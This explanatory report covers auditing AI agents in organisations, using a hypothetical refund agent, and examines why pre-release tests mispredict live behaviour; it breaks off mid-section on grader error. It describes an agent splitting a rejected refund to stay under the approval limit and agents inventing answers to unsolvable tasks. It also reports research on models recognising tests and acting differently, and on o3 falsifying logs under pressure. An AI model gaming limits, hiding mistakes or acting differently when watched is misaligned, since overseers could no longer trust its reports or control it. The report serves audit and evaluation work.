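# Auditing AI agents deployed in organisations: evidence, lifecycle tracking and the gap between tests and behaviour in use

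## What is an enterprise AI agent, and what does auditing one involve?

An AI agent is a computer system in which a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, chooses and carries out a series of actions through other software. For example, a chatbot can tell a customer how to return a broken kettle, but an agent can also look up the order, issue a refund and email a confirmation. Companies now use agents for customer service, insurance paperwork, data analysis and software maintenance, often giving them access to confidential records. Auditing an agent means reconstructing what it did and checking its actions against stated criteria, using evidence that other people can examine.

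Auditors have long checked conventional software, and much of that practice also applies to agents. But the programmer of a conventional refund program fixes its branches in advance, so an auditor can read the code and learn what the program will do with a given order. In an agent, the model chooses the next step as it works, so two runs on the same complaint may take different routes. The auditor therefore learns much less from reading the code and has to rely on records of what the agent did.

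### The parts of an agent

*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines an agent as a model that directs its own processes and tool use instead of following a fixed script. The agent plans, acts, checks the result and adjusts, repeating this loop until the task is done or it needs a person. Anthropic gives the example of an agent filing receipts from a business trip. If the expense system flags a hotel charge as over the nightly cap, the agent may make an unscripted stop to ask whether it should fetch the company's expense policy before trying again.

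A language model on its own produces output such as text. The harness, the software around the model, turns that output into action. It contains the prompts (written instructions), the tool connections, the memory, the permissions and the control flow. A tool call is model output that names a tool and fills in its inputs. The harness checks whether the agent has permission, runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which produces its next step. A trace records the inputs, model outputs, tool calls, results and approvals of one run in order.

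A hypothetical retailer runs a refund agent that reads customer records, issues refunds of up to $200, emails customers and asks a person to approve larger refunds. When a customer writes that a $60 kettle arrived cracked, the model calls the lookup tool to get the order, calls the refund tool with the order number and amount, and writes the email once the payment system confirms the refund. For a $340 coat, the harness holds the refund call until a member of staff approves it. The agent runs 50,000 times a month, so if every run issued one $200 refund, it would pay out $10 million a month without anyone's approval.

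The retailer could write the $200 limit into the prompt, as an instruction that the model usually follows, or build it into the refund tool, which would then reject any larger refund that hadn't been approved. Both versions could use the same model and pass the same tests, but only the tool would still enforce the limit if a customer persuaded the model to make an exception. An auditor who examined only the model would miss this difference.

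An audit should therefore examine the agent's configuration, meaning the exact combination of model version, harness, tools, data sources and permissions in force at a given time. Anthropic similarly argues that a poorly configured harness or an overly permissive tool can expose a well-trained model to attack. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 355 papers, treats the agent as one integrated software system, in which a later change to a prompt, a model or an interface can alter behaviour that developers had already accepted.

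The configuration should also include the rule for human approval, because dropping that rule after the agent is approved changes the system that was approved. *READY or Not* (2026) proposes qualifying an agent for a particular workflow together with its oversight policy. The method measures the combined reliability and cost of the agent and its reviewers, picks the cheapest policy that meets a reliability target, and then tests that choice on held-out cases. In one comparison, two agents needed human review of 39.2% and 29.6% of the work to qualify at the same 76% target. At those rates, the refund agent's 50,000 monthly runs would require 19,600 or 14,800 reviews.

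### Evaluation, monitoring, observability, audit and assurance

People who build agents use these five words loosely. Each answers a different question about the refund agent.

| Term | Question about the refund agent | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | On a set of prepared complaints, how often does it pay the right amount? | Test results |
| Monitoring | Is something going wrong this afternoon, such as refunds at twice the usual rate? | Live counts and alerts |
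| Observability | Can an engineer find out why one run paid $180 for an $18 item? | Traces |
| Audit | Did a person approve every refund above $200 in March before the money left, and can an outsider confirm it? | Traces, approvals, payment records, the policy in force |
| Assurance | Does the retailer have good reason to claim that the agent keeps to its refund policy? | All of the above, with an argument that connects them |

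Observability is the easiest of these to mistake for an audit. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) describes what LangSmith, a widely used tracing product, records: the input and output of each model call, the time it took and the amount of text it consumed. An engineer can use these records to establish what the agent did in a given run, but not whether it had permission to do it. To establish whether a $340 payment complied with policy, an auditor would also need records of who approved it, when, and under which version of the policy.

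Evaluation also differs from assurance. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) distinguishes how an agent behaves in tests from whether a company has enough evidence to deploy, monitor and audit it. Showing that the evidence is sufficient requires an explicit argument that links a claim to its evidence and assumptions. Engineers in safety-critical industries write this argument down as an assurance case.

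More companies record what their AI agents do than test them. In LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, a survey of 1,340 people in late 2025, 89% reported some form of observability and 62% had detailed traces of individual steps, while 52% ran tests on prepared cases and 37% evaluated agents in live use. The observability figures are probably higher than they would be for businesses in general, because LangChain sells an observability product, LangSmith, and 63% of respondents worked in technology.

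### Accountability, auditability and auditing

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three further terms. Accountability, the goal, means that an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and can assign responsibility for a violation. Auditability, the property that makes this possible, means that the system keeps and exposes enough trustworthy evidence. Auditing is the work of reconstructing the system's behaviour, checking it and assigning responsibility. If a system has little auditability, even extensive auditing may not reach a verdict.

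Nian and colleagues give the example of an office agent that reads customer records and emails someone outside the company. The recipient reports the next day that the email disclosed information it should not have. Suppose the log shows the database query and the email, but omits that a policy check blocked an earlier draft, that the agent tried again with altered content, and that a person approved the second attempt. An auditor cannot tell from these entries whether the first draft passed the policy check or the agent got around the policy on a retry. Nian and colleagues conclude that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, and they set five conditions for the record, including that the action can be recovered and that the evidence is protected against tampering.

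Good records do not produce accountability unless someone has to answer for what they show. Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (2026) reports a survey of 2,050 IT and engineering professionals by Splunk, another seller of monitoring tools. Thirty-eight percent said their organisation had not decided which team is responsible for a misbehaving agent. Eighty-five percent thought it important to see when a model invents an answer, but 58% said they could reliably catch it.

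### Who can see what

The company that supplies an agent's model sees only part of what the agent does. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' systems had made through the company's public interface. The researchers could not reliably link separate requests into one session. They also could not tell whether the financial trades in the data were real or simulated, or see any later human review. Likewise, the provider of the refund agent's model might see a request to pay $340 but not the manager's approval.

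The agent vendor, which builds the harness and sells the product, knows the prompts and the control flow, and holds the traces if it hosts the agent. The deployer (here the retailer) has the payment ledger, the approvals and the customer complaints, but it may know the harness only through a settings page and learn of a model change from a release note. A retailer that builds its own agent has both roles and can see more of the evidence.

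An internal auditor works for the deployer but outside the team that runs the agent. She can usually demand the deployer's own records, but can access the vendor's systems only as far as the contract allows. An outside auditor starts with only what the client and its suppliers agree to share. A regulator may have legal power to compel documents but often arrives after a complaint, when some records may no longer exist.

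*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides duties between developers and deployers in a similar way. Developers should build the means for an agent to pause and ask for human input. Deployers should choose how closely people watch, based on how risky and reversible each action is. When agents hand work to other agents or cross organisational boundaries, the operator of the orchestration layer (the software that coordinates them) is responsible for coherent oversight.

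### From design to retirement

An agent passes through six stages, and each leaves evidence that later stages cannot easily replace.

In design, the retailer decides what the agent may do, where the $200 limit sits and what the trace will record. Testing compares the agent's behaviour with those decisions. At release, somebody approves a fixed configuration. Operation produces the traces, complaints and payments. The change stage covers every new model version, prompt edit or added permission, after which the agent should be tested again. At retirement, the retailer withdraws the agent's access but keeps its records, since a customer may dispute a refund months after the last run. *CAGE-1* (2026) adds incident response and access review to these lifecycle duties, and observes that many enterprises still run agents as isolated applications, each with its own prompts, logs and controls.

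The order matters because an auditor can see different things at each stage. Nian and colleagues point out that before release, people can inspect an agent's code and settings but not how it will behave. During a run, software can observe actions and block them as they happen. Afterwards, investigators can gather the evidence that survives, but they cannot recreate evidence that nobody captured.

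Anthropic learned this with Claude Research, in which a lead agent assigns searches to several others working in parallel. Ge and colleagues recount that users complained of the system missing readily available information. The team could not tell whether the cause was bad queries, poor choice of sources or failing tools until it added tracing to the live service. A new release could also arrive while agents were halfway through their work, so the team ran old and new versions side by side and shifted traffic gradually. Two configurations are live at once during such a rollout, and a trace that doesn't record which one the agent was using is hard to use as evidence about either.

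Research covers these stages unevenly. In the survey by Ge and colleagues, testing has the largest share of contributions and requirements the smallest, and much less evidence comes from sustained operation than from controlled experiments.

### How organisations build and check agents in practice

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) describe ordinary practice in unusual detail in *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams, 14 with agents in full production (live use) and six in pilots. They also ran a 47-question online survey, which received 306 valid responses, and based their main analysis on the 86 about systems in production or pilot. They recruited through their own professional networks and events for agent developers, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. All the survey questions were optional, so the headline figures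 are based on fewer than 86 answers.

The agents in the study have limited autonomy. Of 60 respondents, 68% said their agent could run at most ten steps before it needed input from its user, and 47% said at most four. In 16 of the 20 interviewed cases, developers had set the sequence of tasks beforehand. Six teams let their agents read data but not change anything. The refund agent's three or four steps are typical, but it has more freedom than many of these systems because it moves money and writes to customers without asking first.

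The finding that 74% of deployed agents "depend primarily on human evaluation" comes from 31 survey respondents, who ticked every method that gave them confidence in their system's output. About 23 of them (74%) ticked a human method, such as expert review, while 52% ticked methods that use a model, including a second model as grader, and 42% ticked fixed rules. Respondents didn't have to say which method mattered most, so "primarily" is the researchers' interpretation. With so few answers, sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 57% to 86%. The interviews give the interpretation some support. Every interviewed team that used a model as grader paired it with human review, and some sent experts the low-confidence outputs and a random sample of the rest. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no formal benchmark, meaning a curated set of tasks with expected answers.

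Practitioners rely on people partly because they often see automated tests of whole systems as "bordering on useless", according to *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), a study of how they evaluate products built on language models. The study found that they used "vibe checks", informal impressions that few could put into words. But human checking is hard to scale. If a reviewer spent two minutes on each of the refund agent's runs, the retailer would need about 1,670 hours of reading a month, or ten full-time staff.

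Model upgrades also cause problems for these teams, because prompts and tests tuned to one model's behaviour can fail on its successor. One interviewed team kept old models running alongside new ones for this reason.

Newer figures suggest that people are still involved in agents' work, while the longest unattended runs have grown longer. In LangChain's survey, human review (59.8%) was still more common than grading by models (53.3%), but the sample and question differed from those behind the 74% figure, so the two figures don't show a decline in human review. Anthropic estimated in February 2026 that 73% of tool calls had a human involved in some way and that only 0.8% were irreversible. Claude made those classifications, and the example given of an irreversible action, emailing a customer, is one the refund agent performs routinely. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the 99.9th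 percentile of uninterrupted working time rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. The median stayed at around 45 seconds.

*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports the most recent survey. Among respondents whose organisations deploy agents, the share expecting to keep human approval for changes to live systems rose from 20% in July 2026 to 42% in August. Each month's figure came from a separate, self-selected group of VentureBeat readers and panel members (140 people in August), so the size of the increase deserves little weight. The same respondents had reason for caution, since 61% of those whose organisations test before deployment had seen at least one agent or language-model feature pass internal tests and then fail in front of customers within the past year.

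## Why do tests before release mispredict how an agent behaves in use?

A pre-deployment evaluation (any test of an agent before it does real work) measures one configuration on one set of tasks, usually with invented data and stand-in customers. The result predicts behaviour in use only as far as the test conditions match the live ones. Often the conditions don't match, which helps explain why so many of Plumb's respondents had seen an agent pass internal tests and then fail in front of customers.

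A test can differ from live use in its tasks, its tools and data, the harness, the agent's memory, and the people the agent deals with. The model may also recognise the test and behave differently. Researchers have measured some of these effects directly, but the case for others still rests mostly on argument.

### Unrepresentative tasks

People who write tests tend to choose tasks with a clear request and an answer that a program can check. τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, has 115 retail tasks, including returns, and 50 airline tasks. An agent passes a task if it leaves the database in exactly the expected state and its replies contain the required information (*Lost in Simulation*, 2026). Real requests are often vaguer and may have several acceptable outcomes.

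Even if every test task is realistic, a test can mispredict performance if its mix of tasks differs from the mix in use. Suppose the refund agent correctly handles 98% of plain damaged-goods claims and 70% of disputed ones. On a test with 90% plain claims it would score 95.2%, which implies 2,400 failures in 50,000 monthly runs. If only 60% of live claims are plain, the same agent would succeed 86.8% of the time and fail 6,600 times a month.

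In *AlphaEval*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to bring test tasks closer to paid work. They took 94 tasks from seven companies, spent about a month with each, and kept the gaps and unstated rules in the original requests. One company said it needed Word documents converted into a structured data format, but meetings revealed that the work also involved identifying the phases of a clinical trial, extracting rules, matching them to form fields and checking constraints.

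Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored highest of the 14 combinations of model and agent product, with 64.41 out of 100. It scored 83.35 on procurement tasks and 35.91 on choosing job candidates from their CVs, so the average would mislead a company that wanted it for either. Some procurement problems had no solution because their constraints conflicted. In most responses to these, the agents invented a "best effort" answer instead of reporting that no solution existed. Similarly, a refund test made up only of valid claims would miss an agent that gives refunds when the policy allows none.

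AlphaEval tests agents on production-like tasks in isolated software environments (sandboxes), so it does not measure live behaviour. Lu and colleagues describe the low scores as a gap between research and production, but they didn't compare any agent's score with how that agent performed at the companies. The scores therefore show that the tasks are hard, but not how far tests mispredict behaviour in use.

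### Simulated tools and data

Engineers usually test an agent with mock tools, programs that return prepared responses in place of the real payment system or customer database. Conventional testing assumes that engineers can hold conditions steady with fixed data and controlled mocks, but an agent depends on outside services, changing data and human responses. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a review of 262 papers, lists this as one of five mismatches between conventional testing and agents. One unfamiliar response from a tool can alter the rest of a run.

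Suppose the retailer's mock payment tool always confirms a refund at once, but the live system sometimes pays the customer and then times out before confirming. The agent sees an error that never came up in testing, tries again and pays twice. If this happened in 0.5% of runs, with a $60 refund each time, the retailer would lose $15,000 a month. Repeating the tests would not reveal the problem, because the mock tool never times out.

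This literature does not show how much of the gap comes from mock tools. Mirto and colleagues identified their mismatches by reading published work. Lu and colleagues report that the software environments of real agents are hard to reproduce in a sandbox, but they did not test the same agent with both mock and live tools. Such a test would also be awkward for a refund agent, because it would pay out real money when using the live tools.

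### A different harness or different permissions

AlphaEval provides better evidence on the harness because Lu and colleagues ran the same models in several commercial agent products. Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Codex and Claude Code are all built mainly for programming.

| Model | Claude Code | Cursor | GitHub Copilot | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.41 | 61.85 | 61.31 | 53.45 |
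| GPT-5.2 | 39.47 | not run | 54.91 | 47.59 |

Chance accounts for some of these differences. Lu and colleagues repeated only the top configuration, and its three runs had a standard deviation of 1.83 points. They present ±1.83 as a 95% confidence interval, but the usual calculation for three runs gives about ±4.5. That much noise could well explain the 2.6-point difference between Claude Code and Cursor, but would not easily explain the 11-point difference between Claude Code and Codex.

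A retailer can't correct a test score for the harness by adding or subtracting a fixed amount, because the harness's effect depends on the model and the type of work. Claude Code was the best harness for Opus 4.6 and the worst for GPT-5.2. Opus 4.6 scored 24 points lower on finance tasks in Codex than in Claude Code, but only four points lower on procurement. If a vendor tested the refund agent's model in another harness, the score is weak evidence of how the retailer's agent will perform.

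Permissions can mislead testers in the same way, although AlphaEval did not vary them. Testers might set the approval step to approve every request automatically so that runs can finish overnight. The agent would then go live without ever having had a request refused. When a manager rejects the $340 coat refund, the agent might issue two refunds of $170, each below the limit.

### Memory and personalisation

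An agent with memory stores notes from earlier sessions and adds them to later prompts, so the model can receive different inputs when two customers send the same words. A test that starts with an empty memory covers only the agent's first session with a customer.

In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) measured a related effect in chatbots. They recruited 400 users of ChatGPT and 400 users of Gemini, Google's chatbot, in the United States. Participants logged in to their own accounts, pasted in 13 prompts, each in a new chat, and copied the answers into a survey. Nine prompts asked for recommendations, such as films or credit cards, and four came from benchmarks of knowledge and ethics. For the offline comparison, the researchers repeatedly sent the same prompts to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through a programming interface that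 carries nothing over between requests.

Answers from users' accounts varied more than offline answers on all nine recommendation questions. When the prompt asked for companies the user might like, 93% of offline answers included Tesla, compared with 35% of answers from users' accounts. For Patagonia, the figures were 91% and 37%. On one multiple-choice science question, the answers from users' accounts included all four options. The researchers picked the four benchmark questions because their answers already varied offline, so these results are weak evidence about benchmark scores in general.

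Factors other than memory may also have caused these differences. A consumer chatbot can differ from the bare model in its hidden instructions and settings, and 4 of the 32 chats that the researchers could check contained earlier conversation, contrary to the study's instructions. Only 800 of the 1,606 people who started the survey finished it, partly because some didn't want to log in.

A second experiment came closer to isolating the effect of stored history. The researchers simulated ten users by placing a different real chat history before each set of 514 multiple-choice questions. With GPT-4o mini, 23% of the questions got at least one answer that had not appeared in ten offline runs. Another ten offline runs would also have produced some new answers, so the history explains only part of the 23%. The evidence from Gemini 2.0 Flash is firmer, because the model scored lower with the simulated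 users than in any offline run.

Wang and colleagues tested single questions without tools, so applying their result to agents is an inference. It is reasonable because stored notes reach an agent's model in much the same way, and in an agent they can change actions as well as words. If 70% of the refund agent's runs involve returning customers, 35,000 runs a month start with memories that a test with empty memory did not cover. Differences between users are often welcome in film recommendations, but two customers with the same cracked kettle should get the same refund decision. A note that staff once made an exception for one of them might lead the agent to repeat it.

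### Users and attackers who adapt

Testers often have a second language model play the customer, because people are slow and expensive. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 451 people with 31 models as customers, using τ-bench's 165 tasks and the same agent, running on GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models, and its success rate reached 77.8% with the most favourable one.

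The simulated customers, played by GPT-4o, made the agent's work easier. Only 1% of GPT-4o's turns were short messages, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's. Simulated customers also tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers at the start. A real customer may say only that she needs help with a return, and the agent has to find out the rest.

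If the refund agent succeeded in 63.6% of its 50,000 monthly runs instead of the predicted 77.8%, it would fail 7,100 more times a month than the test predicted. This gap is at the top of the range, and it comes from one agent and from paid participants who were role-playing. Four models that developers had trained to imitate users gave success rates below the human figure. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models struggling to follow the role-play instructions, because the models resembled people poorly on other measures.

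A test's definition of success may also differ from that of users. Participants considered 70.6% of the runs that failed τ-bench's automatic check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The participants weren't necessarily right, since a customer may be pleased with a refund that the policy forbids. But if the retailer judges tests by the payment database and live service by customer satisfaction, it will see a gap even when the agent behaves identically in both.

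Attackers are harder to imitate because they change tactics after seeing the agent's replies. A fixed list of attack prompts tests only whether the agent resists those prompts, but a fraudster can keep rewording a false claim until it works, then share the wording. If fraudsters obtained $200 in 1% of the refund agent's runs, the retailer would lose $100,000 a month. Zhou and colleagues' participants had nothing to gain from a wrongful refund, so their results don't show how much worse an agent would do against people who cheat.

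### Evaluation awareness

All the causes so far would mislead testers even if the model treated tests and real work alike. But a model may treat them differently if it recognises that it is probably in a test, which is called evaluation awareness. Recognising a test, saying so, and acting differently as a result are easy to confuse.

Only the combination of recognising and acting differently biases a test. Let *r* be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, *q* its failure rate in those runs, and *p* its failure rate in the rest. Then:

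measured failure rate = *r* × *q* + (1 − *r*) × *p*

If the model behaves in real use as it does in tests it fails to recognise, the live rate is *p*, and the test understates it by *r* × (*p* − *q*). Suppose the refund agent makes 1,000 mistaken payments a month, and conceals 2% of them when it doesn't suspect a test and none when it does. If it recognised the test 90% of the time, the measured concealment rate would be 0.2%, so the retailer would expect two concealed mistakes a month when the actual number would be 20. If recognition didn't affect behaviour, *p* and *q* would be equal and there would be no bias.

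**Recognising a test.** *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six open-weight models, which researchers can download and inspect. The study used a probe, a simple classifier applied to the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The probe was derived from 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one presented it as coming from a real user and the other as coming from an evaluator. At the best layer of each model, the probe ranked a random benchmark question as more test-like than a random real chat over 70% of the time (an AUROC above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance). The benchmark questions and chats also differed in topic, style and length, so the probe may have picked up those differences. A probe can also detect information that the model never uses.

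Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer, and may remark in it that a task looks like a test. Heidari and colleagues used a second model to look for such remarks in responses to an honesty benchmark. It found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's outputs, and the probe's readings barely predicted which outputs did show signs.

Some commercial models say more often that they suspect they are being tested. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a rate of 10 to 15% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in behavioural audits, compared with 1 to 3% for earlier models. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI tracked its o3 model as it was trained to be more capable. The model's stated awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests, which look for deception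 and similar misconduct, but stayed at zero on tests of ability.

The best evidence that models act differently when they recognise a test comes from experiments that alter this recognition and observe what the model then does. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes one such experiment from Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, and the model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which a similar intervention changed how often models complied with harmful requests. However, these interventions may affect more than recognition. Strong ones made one of Heidari and colleagues' models return empty responses.

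Prompts can have a similar effect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes experiments on a model that produces a distinctive marker when it takes a scenario to be a test. Telling the model in the prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation nearly eliminated the marker. Telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. *Measuring non verbalised eval awareness by implanting eval*, a short project at the UK government's AI Security Institute, used models trained to add extra notes to their code during tests. Researchers can estimate how often a model recognises a test without saying so by comparing how often the notes appear with how often it mentions a test. Both studies show how the mechanism works in models built to have it, but not how common it is in other models.

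Awareness of being tested doesn't always improve a model's results. In several of OpenAI's tests, o3's misconduct stayed frequent while it reasoned more and more about grading and oversight. OpenAI calls this reasoning metagaming, a broader category than awareness of being tested. In one test, the model was told that a high score would have unwelcome consequences, such as the loss of some of its abilities. Between late capability training and release, metagaming in that test rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of samples, and misconduct rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. The kind of test a model describes in its reasoning may matter too. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of ability than when it described a test of safety.

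Tests could also overstate misconduct. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) proposes that models misbehave in tests because they conform to what researchers seem to expect. Training models to be more sycophantic made them better at detecting test cues, which is consistent with this explanation but does not establish it.

There is strong evidence that recognising a test can change what some models do in tests of misconduct. There is little evidence about the size, or even the direction, of the effect in an ordinary business agent. OpenAI's zero rate on tests of ability suggests that awareness would hardly affect whether the refund agent calculates the right amount. Awareness matters more if the retailer wants to know whether the agent would hide its mistakes. Some professional evaluators already see it as a reason to withhold a verdict. Heidari and colleagues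 report that one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was aware of being tested.

### What tests before release do well

Tests with these faults can still catch regressions, where a change breaks something that used to work. The retailer can run the same 500 complaints before and after it edits a prompt. Simulated customers may make both versions look better than they are, but a fall in the score from 78% to 70% would still be a warning. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons like this, then checking the ranking of agents on a smaller set of tasks with people.

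Engineers can also use tests to catch repeats of past failures. After the agent pays $180 for an $18 item, for example, they can turn that run into a permanent test case. Ordinary testing works well for rules that code enforces, such as a $200 limit built into the refund tool, because engineers can check them without involving the model. Mirto and colleagues consider conventional software testing still essential for agents, but no longer enough.

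Some stress tests appear to mispredict behaviour because people treat them as forecasts. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model records values that exceed a required threshold, and the prompt strongly pushes it to pursue a given goal. The test measures whether the model falsifies the log to avoid a penalty. Late in o3's capability training, the model misbehaved in 95.2% of runs. This is good evidence that it could falsify records under pressure, but it doesn't show that the model would falsify 95% of the records it keeps in deployment.

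OpenAI's figures for metagaming show how much rates in tests and in use can differ. Metagaming appeared in 54.9% of those same stress-test runs, but reviewers confirmed it in only about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's own conversations with Codex, its coding agent. The figures come from different models, so the exact ratio means little.

### Which causes could better tests remove?

Differences in harness and permissions are the easiest to remove. The retailer can test the exact configuration it plans to release, with an approver who sometimes refuses. It can also remove much of the difference in task mix by sampling test tasks from the records of staff who handled refunds before the agent. If privacy rules allow, it can use copies of real customer memories so that tests start from the states in which the agent will work.

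Better tests would reduce but not eliminate the effects of mock tools and simulated customers. Engineers can make a mock payment tool time out or return conflicting records, but they can only simulate the faults they think of. Making simulated customers more lifelike is also difficult. When Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to behave more like their participants, some features improved, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index. People can replace the simulator for a smaller set of tasks, though they would still be role-playing.

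More plausible tests may also reduce evaluation awareness, which is one reason to build them from production data, as OpenAI does in its Deployment Simulation. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that awareness depended more on how plausible the task was than on how realistic the surrounding scenario was. Testers can't rule out awareness by reading the chain of thought, because a model may recognise a test without saying so.

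Tests before release cannot cover changes that happen afterwards. Fraudsters learn what works on the refund agent once they can use it, and a later change to the model or the payment system creates conditions that did not exist when the retailer ran its tests. There is still little research on this problem. Of the 262 papers that Mirto and colleagues reviewed, 105 dealt mainly with behaviour and only 14 with whether evidence stays valid over time.

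## How much can a clean test record or a sample of logs prove?

Even a test that matched live conditions exactly would leave some doubt about the refund agent, because the retailer can run the test only a limited number of times. Live records also leave doubt, because nobody can read 50,000 traces a month. Statistics can quantify this doubt, but only if the runs meet certain conditions.

### No failures in 300 runs

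Suppose the agent handles 300 test complaints without a mistake. If each run fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An agent that fails 2% of the time would have only about a 0.2% chance of producing 300 clean runs, so the record is good evidence against a failure rate that high. An agent that fails 1% of the time would have about a 5% chance.

By convention, statisticians rule out failure rates that would produce such a good record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the 95% upper bound:

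(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. For 300 clean runs, the bound is 1%, or 500 failures in the agent's 50,000 monthly runs. The retailer would need 3,000 clean runs to lower the bound to 50 failures a month. One failure among the 300 runs would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

The 95% means that if the retailer used this method many times, the bound would fall below the true failure rate at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this agent's failure rate is below 1%.

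Drug researchers call this the rule of three and use it when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 and advises reviewers to check how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. This check matters just as much for agents, because if the retailer's grader catches only 80% of failures, the failure rate after 300 apparently clean runs could be as high as 1.25%.

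The rule also assumes that the test complaints have the same mix as live ones, that the configuration does not change and that the runs are independent. Replaying live complaints comes closer to meeting the first assumption than inventing them does.

### Repeating the same task

An agent that handles a complaint correctly once may mishandle the same complaint later. If it succeeds on 90% of its runs at a task, and the runs are independent, the probability that it succeeds eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

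*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. The more familiar pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. That suits programming, where bad drafts can be discarded, but not retail work, where a mistaken refund may already have been paid. On τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts, but its pass^8 was only about 25%.

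Newer models still lose ground when they have to repeat a success. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) ran each task eight times.

| Model | Success in a single run | Success in all eight runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66% | 31% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 29% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 18% |

If Opus 5.5 had a 69% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded in all eight runs on only about 5% of them. It reached 44% because it succeeds almost every time on some tasks and rarely on others. Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have nearly the same single-run score, but Gemini's successes are more concentrated on tasks it can complete repeatedly. The retailer would find an agent like Gemini easier to manage, because staff could take over the kinds of complaint it usually gets wrong.

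Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested agents on work closer to the refund agent's. They ran each of 507 simulated business workflows, some involving refunds, 20 times, and a program checked the final database for wrong, missing or extra changes. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single runs, but it completed only 47.5% of workflows correctly in all 20 runs (a measure called pass^20). For Kimi K3, the figures were 57.4% and 17.6%.

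The pass^20 figures are probably a little high. Kimi K3's 17.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of the 507 tasks, which suggests that Li and colleagues raised each task's observed success rate to the 20th power. With this method, a task that succeeded in 19 of 20 runs counts as 36% of a success instead of zero. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) shows that the method overestimates pass^k on average. Yao and colleagues' own estimator avoids the bias by taking the share of all possible groups of *k* recorded runs in which every run succeeded. For nine successes in ten runs, it gives a pass^8 of 20%, while raising the success rate to the eighth power gives 43%.

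Progress on consistency has been slow. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released over 24 months and found only small gains in overall reliability. Their reliability score combines consistency, robustness and how well a model predicts its own failures. Models often produced different outcomes when they repeated a task, even with the adjustable randomness in their output turned off where the provider allowed it. Newer models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

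Repeated runs can also make a test look more conclusive than it is. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu, 20 tasks with 20 runs each gave an average success rate of 48%. When they treated the 400 runs as independent, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) was 2.5 percentage points. When they allowed for there being only 20 tasks, it was 7.3 points. Their formula for the squared standard error, with *M* tasks and *N* runs of each, is:

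(variance between tasks + average variance within a task / *N*) / *M*

Running the same tasks more times shrinks only the second term. Suppose the retailer's 300 clean runs were 30 complaints run ten times each. If the agent always handles a given complaint the same way, the retailer has 30 independent results, and the bound is 10% instead of 1%.

### When the grader makes mistakes

A grader can miss a breach of policy or flag a run that was fine. Its sensitivity is the share of actual breaches that it flags, and its specificity is the share of compliant runs that it passes. The share of runs it flags is therefore:

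flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

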